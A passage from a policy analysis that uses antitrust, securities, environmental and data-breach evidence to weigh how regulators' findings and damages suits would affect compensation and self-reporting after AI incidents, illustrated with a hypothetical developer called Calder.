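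Shughart complains that claimants either free-ride on the government's work or bring weak suits to extract a settlement. He supports the second claim with the Georgetown data, in which the average claimant had a 28 percent chance of winning $456,000. If each side's legal costs were $91,200 and a losing defendant paid both, the claimant could expect to gain about $62,000 from a trial and the defendant to lose about $244,000. Both could therefore expect to do better by settling for any amount in between, even though the claimant would probably have lost at trial.

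Davis and Lande reply that nobody pays $50 million to settle a nuisance suit. They also found at least one outside sign of merit in 53 of their 60 cases, such as a criminal penalty, a government settlement or a ruling that let the suit proceed. This is a good answer for the cases they studied, but they chose those cases for their size and success. Shughart was describing suits with an average award of less than half a million dollars, so both could be right.

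The evidence on who gets the money is mixed. Lande and Davis could work out the lawyers' share in 30 of the original 40 cases. It was between 30 and 33 percent in 17 of those 30, but only 5 to 7 percent in three of the five largest. Fees therefore took a substantial part of most recoveries, but not all of the money. There is more support for Crane's objection that the real victims are often distant consumers, too numerous to find and pay. Buyers who had not dealt directly with the violator received only about a tenth of the money in those 40 cases.

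Lancieri (2025), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, defends private suits on different grounds. Public enforcement varies with each administration, and large companies can wait for a lenient one. US wireless companies, for example, needed three attempts over ten years to reduce the market from four competitors to three. Private claimants keep suing regardless of who is in office, so Lancieri sees them as partial insurance against weak regulators.

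Lancieri also warns that too many suits can damage public enforcement. He coded all 474 Supreme Court antitrust decisions over 130 years and found that almost every one that significantly changed the law after the mid-1970s arose from a private suit. The justices had come to see many private suits as misguided, and the limits they set also bound the government, because public and private enforcers rely on much the same legal standards. Lancieri would keep triple damages and let more people sue, but have judges screen out weak claims early. He would also create "super-complainants" with a special role in enforcement.

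The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois lack this insurance, because victims cannot sue under them if an attorney general loses interest.

### Why success rates do not measure the effect of a finding

Victims of the 36 cartels with earlier convictions recovered 81 percent of the overcharge on average. The average for all 71 cartels was 66 percent, so victims of the other 35 must have recovered about 50 percent on average. This gap of roughly 30 percentage points does not by itself show how much a conviction adds to what victims recover.

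Prosecutors prefer cases with good evidence, which claimants would be more likely to win anyway, so comparing suits that follow enforcement with other suits can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 AI incidents and a regulator's findings have no effect on private suits. Victims win 70 percent of the time in the 50 incidents with strong evidence and 20 percent of the time in the 50 with weak evidence. If the regulator pursues 40 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, victims will win 60 percent of suits over the incidents it pursues and 30 percent of the others.

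| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Expected wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator acted | 40 | 10 | 28 + 2 = 30 | 60% |
| Regulator did not act | 10 | 40 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 30% |

Victims would appear to be twice as likely to win after a finding, although the finding did nothing.

Selection can also hide an effect. Connor and Lande suggest that the Justice Department may prefer to prosecute the cartels that did the most damage. Victims of the biggest cartels tend to recover smaller shares of their losses, so this preference would make convictions look less useful than they are. Settlement can hide an effect too, because if a finding leads defendants to settle all the easy cases, only the doubtful ones reach a judge. Findings could therefore help claimants a great deal even though Kauper and Snyder found that stand-alone claimants did just as well in court as follow-on claimants.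 A finding may also encourage people with weaker claims to sue, which would lower the average success rate of follow-on suits.

To isolate the effect of a finding, a researcher would need similar cases in which something close to chance decided whether the regulator made one. Some agencies might assign complaints at random to investigators who differ in strictness, and a researcher could then compare victims whose complaints went to strict investigators with the rest. If a regulator scored incidents and investigated only those above a cutoff, a researcher could compare the cases just above and just below it, which would be nearly alike. A researcher with access to confidential negotiations could compare offers in the same lawsuit shortly before and after a decision, though part of the effect would come earlier if the parties expected the decision.

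In July 2005, Germany made competition authorities' final decisions binding in private damages suits but not in injunction suits. If binding findings help claimants, damages suits should have become more successful relative to injunction suits after that date. Peyer's eight follow-on cases are far too few to test this. The same reform abolished a restriction on who could claim damages, so even a larger sample would mix the effects of the two changes.

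### What overcharge claims have that AI injury claims lack

Cartel investigations help plaintiffs prove loss as well as fault. Connor and Lande note that evidence from a criminal case, such as details of how the cartel operated, helps economists build better models of the overcharge. Economists can then use one model to estimate losses for thousands of buyers. The lysine cartel's overcharge was about 16 percent of its sales, so a company with invoices for $1 million of lysine could claim about $160,000 before damages are tripled.

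Calder's injured patients could not share a model in this way, because each would have to prove causation separately.

Triple damages also increase the amount of money at stake in antitrust suits. Most injury claims have no equivalent, although juries can sometimes add punitive damages. In *Settlements in Private Antitrust Litigation*, Perloff and Rubinfeld fitted a model of settlement to the Georgetown data and simulated the effect of a smaller damages multiplier. In the simulation, the settlement rate fell sharply, and claimants' willingness to sue also changed. AI cases may therefore settle less often than antitrust cases.

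Cartel claimants also have an advantage over people injured by AI in whom they can collect from. US law makes each cartel member liable for the whole loss, so a buyer can collect from whichever members have money. If an AI developer, an application builder and a pharmacy all contributed to an injury, some states would limit each one's payment to its own share of the fault.

Antitrust findings are stronger than findings under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The 36 cartels with the higher recovery rates had criminal convictions, which require a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The AI laws provide for civil penalties. A state needs less proof to win those, and a developer can more easily settle without admitting anything.

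## Studies of shareholder suits after securities enforcement

SEC cases are a closer comparison for AI enforcement than cartel convictions are, because they are civil and usually end without an admission. Shareholders who sue tend to get larger settlements when the SEC also acts over the same conduct. But their suits usually begin before the SEC's case, and they recover a much smaller share of their losses than cartel victims do.

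### How a shareholder class action works

If a listed company misleads investors about something important, its share price may be too high. People who buy at that price lose money when the truth emerges and the price falls, and they can sue together to recover their losses. Correia and Klausner write in *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?* that these investors must prove that a reasonable investor would have considered the misstatement important, that the company made it intentionally or with extreme recklessness, and that it caused their losses. They must also prove how much they lost.

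Suppose Calder's shares trade on a stock exchange, and its annual report says it tests every update for dosing errors. A year later, investors learn that it ran no such tests on the fatal update, and the shares fall from $10 to $8. The market fell 2 percent that day. If Calder's shares normally move with the market, they would have lost 20 cents anyway, so the news accounts for $1.80. Investors who bought 10 million shares after the statement and still held them could claim $18 million.

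Since 1995, US law has made shareholder suits harder to start. Shareholders must state specific facts that strongly suggest intent, and they generally can't demand documents from the company until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. An SEC complaint can supply those facts, because the SEC can demand documents and testimony before it sues.

### Which comes first

Class action lawyers typically sue within weeks or even days of bad news about a company, according to Correia and Klausner, whereas the SEC investigates for about two years before it decides whether to act. Choi also reports, in *Measuring the Impact of SEC Enforcement Decisions*, that most class actions begin before any SEC enforcement action. In 74.5 percent of the SEC actions from 2005 to 2018 that Choi studied, the violation was already public. For example, shares in Weatherford, an oil services company, fell 10.1 percent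 in March 2011 after it admitted accounting errors. The SEC brought its case, with a $140 million penalty, in September 2016.

However, filing dates can hide the SEC's influence on private suits. Cox and Thomas (2003), in *SEC Enforcement Heuristics*, chose not to compare filing dates because news of an informal SEC inquiry may have prompted a suit that appears to have come before the SEC acted. Such inquiries are common. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020) estimates that the SEC is investigating 10 percent of listed companies in an average year, and that investigations last three years on average.

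"Follow-on" is therefore a misleading label for most of these suits, and researchers usually call the SEC's case "parallel". A suit may start as a stand-alone claim and gain support from the SEC later, as Leo Shore's suit against Parklane did.

Private suits can also affect what the SEC collects. In 2010, State Street Bank agreed to pay injured investors about $255 million in an SEC case. The bank had already paid them roughly $350 million, partly through a class action settlement, and the SEC amount reflected those payments. Adding up the headline amounts in public and private cases can therefore overstate a company's liability.

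### Whether official action moves the share price

Damages depend on how far the share price falls when the truth comes out, so it matters whether a regulator's action causes a fall of its own. Choi found that prices fell by an average of 2.73 percent, after allowing for market movements, on the day a violation first became public, but showed no clear change on the day the SEC announced its action. An earlier study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, which Choi cites, found much larger average falls of about 25 percent on the first news and 9.6 percent on the first official action. That study covered only financial misrepresentation, whereas Choi included technical breaches such as poor record-keeping.

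A finding could thus add a lot to shareholders' losses only if it reveals new facts. Calder's shares might fall once when hospitals report the bleeding and again when the regulator reveals the missing tests. Shareholders could more easily link the second fall to the false statement, since the first might reflect only the expected cost of patients' lawsuits.

An investigation that ends without charges may still lower a company's stock price once investors hear of it. David Solomon and Eugene Soltes compared companies that disclosed an SEC fraud investigation with companies that kept theirs quiet. Among those the SEC never charged, the companies that disclosed did almost 13 percent worse on the stock market over the following year. Companies with more serious problems may have felt more pressure to disclose, so disclosure itself may not have caused the whole gap. Still, a developer that knew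 of this result would have a reason to keep an investigation secret for as long as it lawfully could.

### Settlements with and without an SEC case

Cox and Thomas examined 248 class actions that settled between 1990 and 2001. The SEC had brought a case over the same conduct in 37 of them. The median settlement was $7.2 million in those 37 and $4.8 million in the other 211. Suits with an SEC case also settled faster, after a median of 16.6 months, compared with 23.8 months for the rest.

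The companies the SEC pursued were smaller, so company size does not explain the larger settlements. But their investors bought at inflated prices for longer, a median of 12.5 months rather than 9, so more investors had probably lost money. That would have raised settlements even if the SEC's work had made no difference.

*Public and Private Enforcement of the Securities Laws* (Cox and Thomas, 2004) extended the sample to 389 settlements and compared each with an estimate of the investors' losses.

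| Settlements | Number | Median settlement | Median share of losses recovered | Median months to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2003, no SEC case | 316 | $5.3 million | 6.1% | 26.3 |
| 1990–2003, SEC case | 73 | $8.0 million | 6.5% | 23.7 |
| Before 2002, no SEC case | 248 | $5.0 million | 6.6% | 24.1 |
| Before 2002, SEC case | 52 | $6.6 million | 8.3% | 23.1 |
| From 2002, no SEC case | 68 | $5.6 million | 4.3% | 30.2 |
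| From 2002, SEC case | 21 | $16.0 million | 2.4% | 24.9 |

Over the whole period, settlements were about 50% larger when there was an SEC case, but investors recovered almost the same share of their losses with or without one. The difference in speed had also shrunk to less than three months, and chance could explain it.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, the median market value of the SEC's targets in the sample rose from $135 million to $1.8 billion. Their settlements became much bigger, yet investors recovered a smaller share of their losses than in suits without an SEC case. Larger losses explain this pattern better than stronger evidence does, although the pattern is based on only 21 settlements.

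SEC cases may have helped most by preventing very low settlements. In the first sample, 64 percent of settlements without an SEC case recovered less than a tenth of investors' losses, compared with 46 percent of settlements with one. About a quarter of these low settlements without an SEC case recovered less than 2 percent, while no settlement with an SEC case recovered so little. This advantage may not have lasted, because half of the settlements with an SEC case from 2002 onwards recovered 2.4 percent or less.

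Cartel victims recovered a median of 37 percent of the overcharge, about six times the share that investors recovered here. Researchers estimate the two kinds of loss differently, so the comparison is rough. If Calder's shareholders recovered 6.1 percent of $18 million, they would receive about $1.1 million. But these settlements are more than twenty years old, so they are a weak basis for predicting what shareholders would recover today.

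### Whether the SEC chooses stronger cases

As in antitrust, how the government chooses its cases could explain some of the difference between suits with and without a government case. When Cox and Thomas tested several possible explanations together, a company's financial distress was the best predictor of SEC action. Investors' losses did not reliably predict it, although the SEC says it considers how much harm a violation caused. If AI regulators also pursued struggling companies, their findings would often be against developers with little money to pay victims.

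Choi and Pritchard (2016), in *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions*, argue that many comparisons of class actions with SEC suits are unfair to private lawyers. The SEC decides whether to sue after a long investigation, while private lawyers must decide before they can see the company's documents. Choi and Pritchard therefore compared class actions with SEC investigations, including those that did not lead to a suit, and sorted companies into three groups.

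- **Both an investigation and a class action.** These cases were the most likely to produce a settlement. Investors also lost the most confidence in these companies, judging by measures such as how much institutional investors reduced their holdings.
- **A class action only.** These cases settled more often than those with only an SEC investigation, and for larger amounts. Chief executives and finance chiefs were also more likely to resign.
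- **An SEC investigation only.** Share prices fell less when these violations became public than they did in cases with only a class action.

Choi and Pritchard conclude that the SEC is not clearly better than private lawyers at finding fraud. *The road not taken*, a study of accounting cases from 1995 to 2012, is more favourable to the SEC. It compares cases in which the SEC imposed sanctions with class actions that settled without an SEC case. The SEC's cases involved larger and longer-lasting misstatements, even though settlements were larger in the class actions without an SEC case.

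These results are compatible because the SEC drops many weak cases between opening an investigation and imposing a sanction. AI regulators would probably do the same. A patient's lawyer would therefore learn much less about the strength of a claim from news that a regulator had opened an inquiry into Calder than from the regulator's decision to bring a case.

### Who pays

Executives who mislead investors rarely use their own money to compensate them. Correia and Klausner studied suits filed between 2000 and 2011 and found 878 that settled with money from the company and its insurer. Individual defendants contributed to only 43 of those settlements. The SEC made individuals pay much more often, in 205 of 297 cases, and in 101 cases it permanently barred people from running public companies.

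The contrast remains when the SEC and shareholders pursue the same misconduct. Correia and Klausner found 196 pairs of cases in which the SEC had penalised an individual and shareholders had also sued. In 172 of them, no individual paid anything towards the class action settlement.

This happens because both sides find it convenient. Executives want to avoid a trial that could ruin them, and they can usually get the company and its insurer to pay. The claimants' lawyers, who typically receive 25 to 30 percent of the settlement, have little reason to care where the money comes from.

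Current shareholders therefore bear much of the cost, directly or through higher insurance premiums. Many of them did nothing wrong, and some were victims. A pension fund that bought Calder's shares at the inflated price and kept them would receive part of the settlement, but the cost of the settlement would lower the value of those shares. Shareholders as a group would be poorer by the amount of the lawyers' fees.

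That weakens the case for these suits as compensation, but they may still deter executives by threatening their jobs. Correia and Klausner found that executives were more likely to leave after a class action, though less so than after an SEC case, and that those who left had trouble finding a similar post at another public company. The SEC's median penalty on individuals was $75,000, so losing a job could cost an executive more. Crane objects to antitrust damages because the managers responsible have usually left before the company pays, but this objection applies less to shareholder suits because they begin quickly.

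Shareholders' claims could also leave less money for injured people. If Calder paid shareholders $5 million from its own funds, only $45 million would remain for the patients. US bankruptcy law generally ranks shareholders' fraud claims below other creditors' claims. This ranking would protect the patients if Calder failed before paying the shareholders, but a settlement already paid might not be recoverable.

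### How an AI incident could become a securities claim

A finding about an AI incident could help shareholders most by proving that an earlier safety statement was false. Courts usually treat a promise to "take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. But "we test every update for dosing errors" is a factual claim that the regulator's finding against Calder would contradict.

The finding might not prove intent. If an engineer had skipped the tests without telling anyone, the executives who signed the annual report could say they believed it was accurate. Shareholders would need other evidence, such as internal messages showing that the executives knew. A finding on who knew about the missing tests, and when, would help shareholders much more than a finding of breach alone.

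The safety frameworks and model reports that the new state laws require will give shareholders more statements to check against a regulator's findings. If a court found that a publicly traded developer had skipped an assessment promised in its framework, and the news lowered the share price, the judgment could support a securities claim even if nobody was injured.

Developers face a stricter rule when they first sell shares to the public. Investors who sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents need not prove that the company intended to mislead them, or even that it was careless. A developer preparing to go public therefore has a strong reason to check every factual claim about safety in those documents.

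Companies can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. In 2018, Google discovered that a software fault had exposed the private data of users of Google+, its social network. According to the shareholders who later sued, staff warned in an internal memo that making the fault public would attract regulators' attention, and the company did not disclose it. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer that concealed an incident for fear of regulators could face a similar claim.

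Some securities cases already concern AI, though mostly companies' claims about what it can do. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's order, Presto had claimed that its system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still required human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied this. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had understated how long it would need to add advanced AI to its Siri voice assistant.

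Under US law, shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. The claimed harm includes the cost of the resulting copyright and privacy suits. If courts accept this theory, a regulator's finding that leads to many injury claims could also lead to a suit against the directors for failing to prevent them.

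Developers without publicly traded shares are much less exposed to shareholder suits. California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's private investors could sue if it had deceived them when they bought their shares, but there is no public market in which thousands of people could suffer the same loss on the same day.

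### What companies have told investors about AI risks

A securities claim depends on what the company told investors before the incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents since 2016 with the risks companies described in their SEC filings. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and human reviewers checked samples. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

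| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Disclosure also varies widely by type of harm and by company. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but for only 2 percent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, compared with 41 percent for Meta.

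Companies rarely changed their warnings after an incident. They themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and only about 1 percent led a company to add details to its existing warning. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Allmendinger and colleagues note that describing a past event as only a possibility can mislead investors, but they do not treat a missing disclosure as illegal.

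Companies must disclose only what matters to investors, so they often won't have to disclose an AI harm. Sixty injuries could threaten Calder's survival but might barely move Alphabet's share price. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because no single incident was large enough to matter to its investors. Securities suits may therefore put more pressure on small listed developers than on the largest ones, even when the injuries are the same.

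The study also leaves out private companies. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents collected involved no company registered with the SEC, and OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Regulators' findings could change what companies have to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that authorities could make harm to the public a financial risk for the company, for example through fines. Damages suits that relied on a finding would have a similar effect. Once a type of incident could cost a company enough to matter to investors, they could have grounds to sue if the company left it out of its filings.

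Companies might respond with warnings too general to be of much use to investors. This seems to have happened with cybersecurity. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but that the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. Requiring specific facts may work better. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A similar rule for AI could require listed developers to report how many serious incidents they had and what a regulator concluded about each.

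## Evidence on whether fear of lawsuits reduces self-reporting

In the economic model, Calder saved $17 million by staying silent, because reporting itself would have made it much more likely to have to pay damages. Experiments with simulated cartels suggest that people report less when they face damages. Real cartels also reported themselves less often around the time damages suits spread in Europe, but the fall has several other possible causes. In environmental and data-breach law, inspections and legal duties lead many companies to report even though they could be sued.

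### Two cartel experiments

Competition authorities offer leniency, meaning immunity or a reduced fine, to companies that report their own cartels, but these companies can still be sued for damages. Lufthansa exposed an air-cargo cartel and paid no fine, but the railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion, more than twice the European Commission's total fines on the cartel of €776 million.

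Researchers cannot easily measure how such suits affect reporting, because they cannot count the cartels that nobody reports. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, therefore created cartels in a laboratory. They put 144 students in Düsseldorf into groups of three competing sellers. Each period had up to four stages:

1. The sellers chose whether to discuss prices. If all three agreed, they had formed a cartel.
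2. Each seller chose a price from 101 to 110 points for a product that cost 100 to make. Only the cheapest seller made a sale, and sellers who tied shared it. Three sellers who all charged 110 earned 3.3 points each, compared with 0.3 points each at 101.
3. Any member could report the cartel at a cost of 1 point. The first to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full. If nobody reported, the authority had a 15 percent chance of discovering the cartel.
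4. In the version with damages, a cartel that came to light had a 95 percent chance of having to repay 60 percent of everything it had overcharged. The members split the bill equally, whether or not they had reported.

Some groups could exchange only proposed prices, while others could chat freely. The table gives averages for the 32 groups that played first without damages and then with them.

| | Prices only, no damages | Prices only, damages | Free chat, no damages | Free chat, damages |
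|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers outside a cartel who tried to form one | 62% | 39% | 58% | 23% |
| Groups outside a cartel that formed one | 21% | 2% | 27% | 6% |
| Cartel members who reported | 46% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Periods in which a cartel existed | 24% | 6% | 33% | 16% |
| Average market price | 102.7 | 101.7 | 105.9 | 107.0 |

Damages clearly discouraged sellers from forming cartels. Reporting also fell, but so few cartels remained that chance could explain the difference. Another 16 groups played in the reverse order, and a comparison with them showed no effect on reporting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that damages deter violations than that they discourage self-reporting.

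In the groups that could chat, prices rose slightly even though cartels became rarer. Some sellers agreed at the start to charge 110 forever and never discuss prices again. One wrote, "Always 110, no more communication and no reports." Once the authority had broken up their cartel, they could keep the high price without creating new evidence.

In a further test with 48 students, Bodnar and colleagues exempted the first member to report from damages and made the other two pay. The share of members who reported rose from 43 to 69 percent. These students could exchange only prices, so the test does not show whether the exemption would work among people who can talk freely.

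A second experiment casts doubt on that. In *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025), 118 students in France played in pairs and could chat freely. They could also report after the authority had opened an investigation, as many real companies do.

| Who pays damages after a report | Periods with a cartel | Members who reported | Members who reported during an investigation |
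|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| Both firms, half each | 48% | 11% | 24% |
| Only the firm that did not report | 59% | 13% | 21% |
| The firm that did not report pays its half, and a public fund pays the other | 35% | 18% | 31% |

Reporting fell by more than half when both firms had to pay damages. Simple comparisons between pairs could not rule out chance, but an analysis that adjusted for the players' characteristics found a clear effect. Exempting the firm that reported, at the other's expense, made little difference. If both firms reported, each had only a 50% chance of being exempt, which made the exemption less attractive.

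Cartels also became more common when firms faced damages, the opposite of what Bodnar and colleagues found. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that players trusted each other more because each knew the other had less reason to report.

That explanation would not apply to Calder, which has no co-conspirator to trust, but the added cost of reporting would. The students won or lost a few euros in a game where they had chosen to break the rules, so the experiments can suggest the direction of the effect on a developer but not its size.

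### Leniency applications since 2015

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence is the number of companies that apply for leniency. EU countries wrote the 2014 directive on competition damages into national law by 2018, and applications fell over the same period. In *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement* (2022), Meester and Westrik report that the average number of applications per jurisdiction fell from 12 in 2015 to 4.4 in 2020. Of 40 jurisdictions with an active programme and enough data, 29 received fewer applications in 2020 than in 2015, and only six received more.

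Applications have since partly recovered. The table converts the OECD's published yearly changes, which exclude the United States, into an index with 2015 set at 100.

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 75 | 78 | 67 | 36 | 41 | 50 | 79 | 63 |

In 2023, authorities received 383 applications, the most since 2016, according to OECD (2025). The number then fell by a fifth in 2024.

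Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, looked at nine EU countries that had many leniency applications and had recently made damages suits easier. In most, applications declined after the change. But in some countries the decline began before the change, and in others applications later rose again. Companies may have reacted before the new rules took effect, so an early decline does not rule out the prospect of damages suits as a cause.

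There are several other possible causes:

- **The pandemic.** Authorities could not easily raid offices in 2020, so cartels had less reason to fear discovery. Applications fell by 46 percent that year.
- **Less detection.** Authorities that receive many confessions may spend less effort looking for cartels themselves. Meester and Westrik found that the average number of investigations authorities opened on their own initiative fell by 38 percent between 2015 and 2020.
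- **Fewer cartels.** Very large fines between 2016 and 2018 may have deterred companies from colluding, leaving fewer cartels to report.
- **Cost and complexity.** A company whose cartel operated in many countries may have to apply to several authorities and cooperate with each for years.

Two facts suggest that damages suits were not the main cause. Applications also fell sharply in the United States, where cartel victims have been able to sue for triple damages for more than a century. Applications elsewhere more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, although the threat of damages remained. MAN, the truck maker that escaped a fine by exposing the trucks cartel, still faces damages awards worth millions of euros in Spain.

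Leniency also still produces cases. It led to two of the European Commission's three cartel cases in 2025 and all three in the United Kingdom, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

The threat of damages may discourage reporting more when companies gain less from it. Mondaq's *The EC leniency programme hamstrung by private litigation* argues that private suits are more likely to deter the second or third cartel member to report than the first. The first avoids the whole fine, which can be enormous, while later applicants get an uncertain discount. AI developers in the United States would resemble the later applicants. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so waiving it could save a developer less than a single wrongful-death claim would cost.

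### Laws that protect companies that report

A company that confesses to taking part in a cartel is often the easiest member to sue. According to Lapenta, it has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first. If each member is liable for the whole loss, victims can demand full compensation from the company that came forward. Legislators have responded by limiting what that company owes or who can read its confession.

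The United States limits what a company with leniency must pay claimants. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), the company owes only the actual loss on its own sales, rather than triple the loss on the whole cartel's sales. It also owes the claimants' legal fees and any interest. In return, it must tell the claimants what it knows and give them relevant documents. The judge in the private case decides whether it has cooperated enough. Congress made the law permanent in 2020.

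In Europe, the dispute was mostly about whether victims could read companies' confessions. In 2008, Germany's competition authority fined several makers of decor paper. Pfleiderer, a customer, wanted to read the authority's file, including the leniency applications, to prepare a damages claim. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not forbid this, and that national judges had to weigh the victim's interest in compensation against the need to protect leniency programmes in each case. The German court then refused access, but companies elsewhere could not know in advance what a judge would decide.

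The 2014 directive replaced this case-by-case approach with a fixed rule. Courts may never order anyone to disclose a leniency statement, and a claimant who obtains one from an authority's file cannot use it as evidence. The rule covers what the company wrote for the authority, but not emails and other documents that already existed. A similar rule for AI would keep Calder's report to the regulator out of court but let the patients' lawyers demand the company's test records.

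The directive also limits the liability of a company with full immunity, which owes damages only to its own direct and indirect customers unless the other members cannot pay the remaining victims. A company that receives only a reduced fine gets no such limit.

### How damages could encourage reporting

Both the American and the European rules try to make damages less of an obstacle to reporting. *Leniency and Damages* (Buccirossi, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020) argues that damages can instead give companies a reason to report. It proposes that the first company to report should owe as little as possible and that victims should have full access to the authority's evidence, including the confession.

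Hungary had a similar rule before the directive. A company with immunity paid damages only if the other cartel members could not. Suppose three companies of equal size formed a cartel and overcharged their customers by $30 million in total.

| Rule | What the company that reports owes | Can victims use its confession? |
|---|---|---|
| ACPERA | $10 million, plus legal fees and interest | The company must help them |
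| EU directive | $10 million, or more if the others cannot pay | No |
| Hungary's earlier rule | Nothing, unless the others cannot pay | Yes |

If all three companies normally pay $10 million each, a company gains nothing by reporting under the EU directive. Under the Hungarian rule, the company that reports pays nothing and the other two pay $15 million each, so each company has $15 million to gain by reporting first. Letting victims see the confession increases this incentive, because it makes them more likely to win against the companies that stayed silent. The directive hides the confession, which protects the silent companies as well as the one that reported.

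VoxEU's *Leniency, damages, and EU competition policy*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that victims are fully compensated only if the remaining cartel members can together pay for the whole loss.

The experiments tested only one of this proposal's two conditions. Exempting the first company to report increased reporting in the Düsseldorf experiment but not in the French one. Neither experiment let victims use a confession as evidence, so neither shows how well the two conditions would work together.

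The proposal is hard to apply to an AI incident with a single responsible company. If the law exempted Calder from damages, the sixty patients would have nobody else to collect from. The proposal could work better if several companies shared the blame. Suppose Calder had built its chatbot on another developer's model and both had ignored warnings about dosing errors. Exempting the first to report would give each a reason to go to the regulator quickly, but also to blame the other before anyone understood the cause.

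A public fund could pay victims instead. Brisset and Peterlé took this idea from the SEC, which can put the penalties it collects into a "Fair Fund" for harmed investors. But in the earlier example, the $10 million fine would cover only a fifth of the patients' $50 million in damages, and the regulator would collect just $2 million if Calder reported itself. A fund for AI injuries would therefore need another source of money, such as a levy on developers.

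Private suits can also encourage reporting by making silence riskier. Lapenta describes two economic models in which stand-alone suits help leniency programmes, because victims may expose a cartel that the authority would have missed. Follow-on suits don't have this effect because they begin only after the authority has acted. Similarly, in the earlier example, reporting cost Calder less than silence if its patients were likely enough to win damages without a regulator's help.

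### Voluntary reports of environmental violations

Environmental violations are a closer comparison than cartels, because AI incidents are more often accidents or missed safety steps than secret agreements. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Under this Audit Policy, a company with a system for finding violations can avoid the whole punitive part of the penalty, although the agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

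Reports under the policy are voluntary and not secret. The EPA said it would publish the terms of its agreements with companies that used the policy. The policy binds only the agency, so it does not stop private parties from suing. Companies that reported therefore accepted some risk of a lawsuit.

The threat of inspection seems to be part of why facilities report their own violations. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more, and that facilities that disclosed faced fewer inspections later. But regulators tend to inspect facilities they already suspect, and these may have more violations to report, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

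Many states went further than the EPA. According to Stafford's *State Adoption of Environmental Audit Initiatives* (2006), almost half of all states passed laws granting audit privilege, immunity or both. Privilege keeps a company's internal environmental audit out of court. Immunity protects the company from penalties for violations it finds in an audit and discloses. The EPA opposed audit privilege because it could hide evidence from the public.

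Short and Toffel found that facilities disclosed more when they had immunity from government penalties. This does not show that companies feared private suits or that privilege would have reassured them. It does support one of the economic model's remedies, raising the chance of catching companies that stay silent. An AI regulator could do this by inspecting incident logs or testing models without waiting for a report.

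The Audit Policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. Calder could have used such a policy if it had discovered the missing dosage tests before anyone was hurt, but not after sixty people had serious bleeding. A similar policy for AI would be most useful for finding safety failures early, when there are few or no victims who could sue the developer.

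### Mandatory notices of data breaches

Companies that lose personal data usually must report it. California's law requiring them to notify the people affected took effect in 2003, and all fifty states have had such laws since 2018. The notices are effectively public, since a company may send them to millions of people and several state attorneys general publish them online. Lawyers can use them to find clients for a class action.

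In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal data breach lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds that a company would be sued were 3.5 times greater if people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower if the company had offered free credit monitoring. Companies settled 30 percent more often when claimants alleged a financial loss or a judge had certified a class.

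The credit-monitoring result suggests that a company can reduce its legal risk by helping victims when it notifies them. It does not prove this, because companies that offer help may differ in other ways, such as how well they handled the breach. Calder could try this by paying for its users' blood tests and medical care as soon as it warned them.

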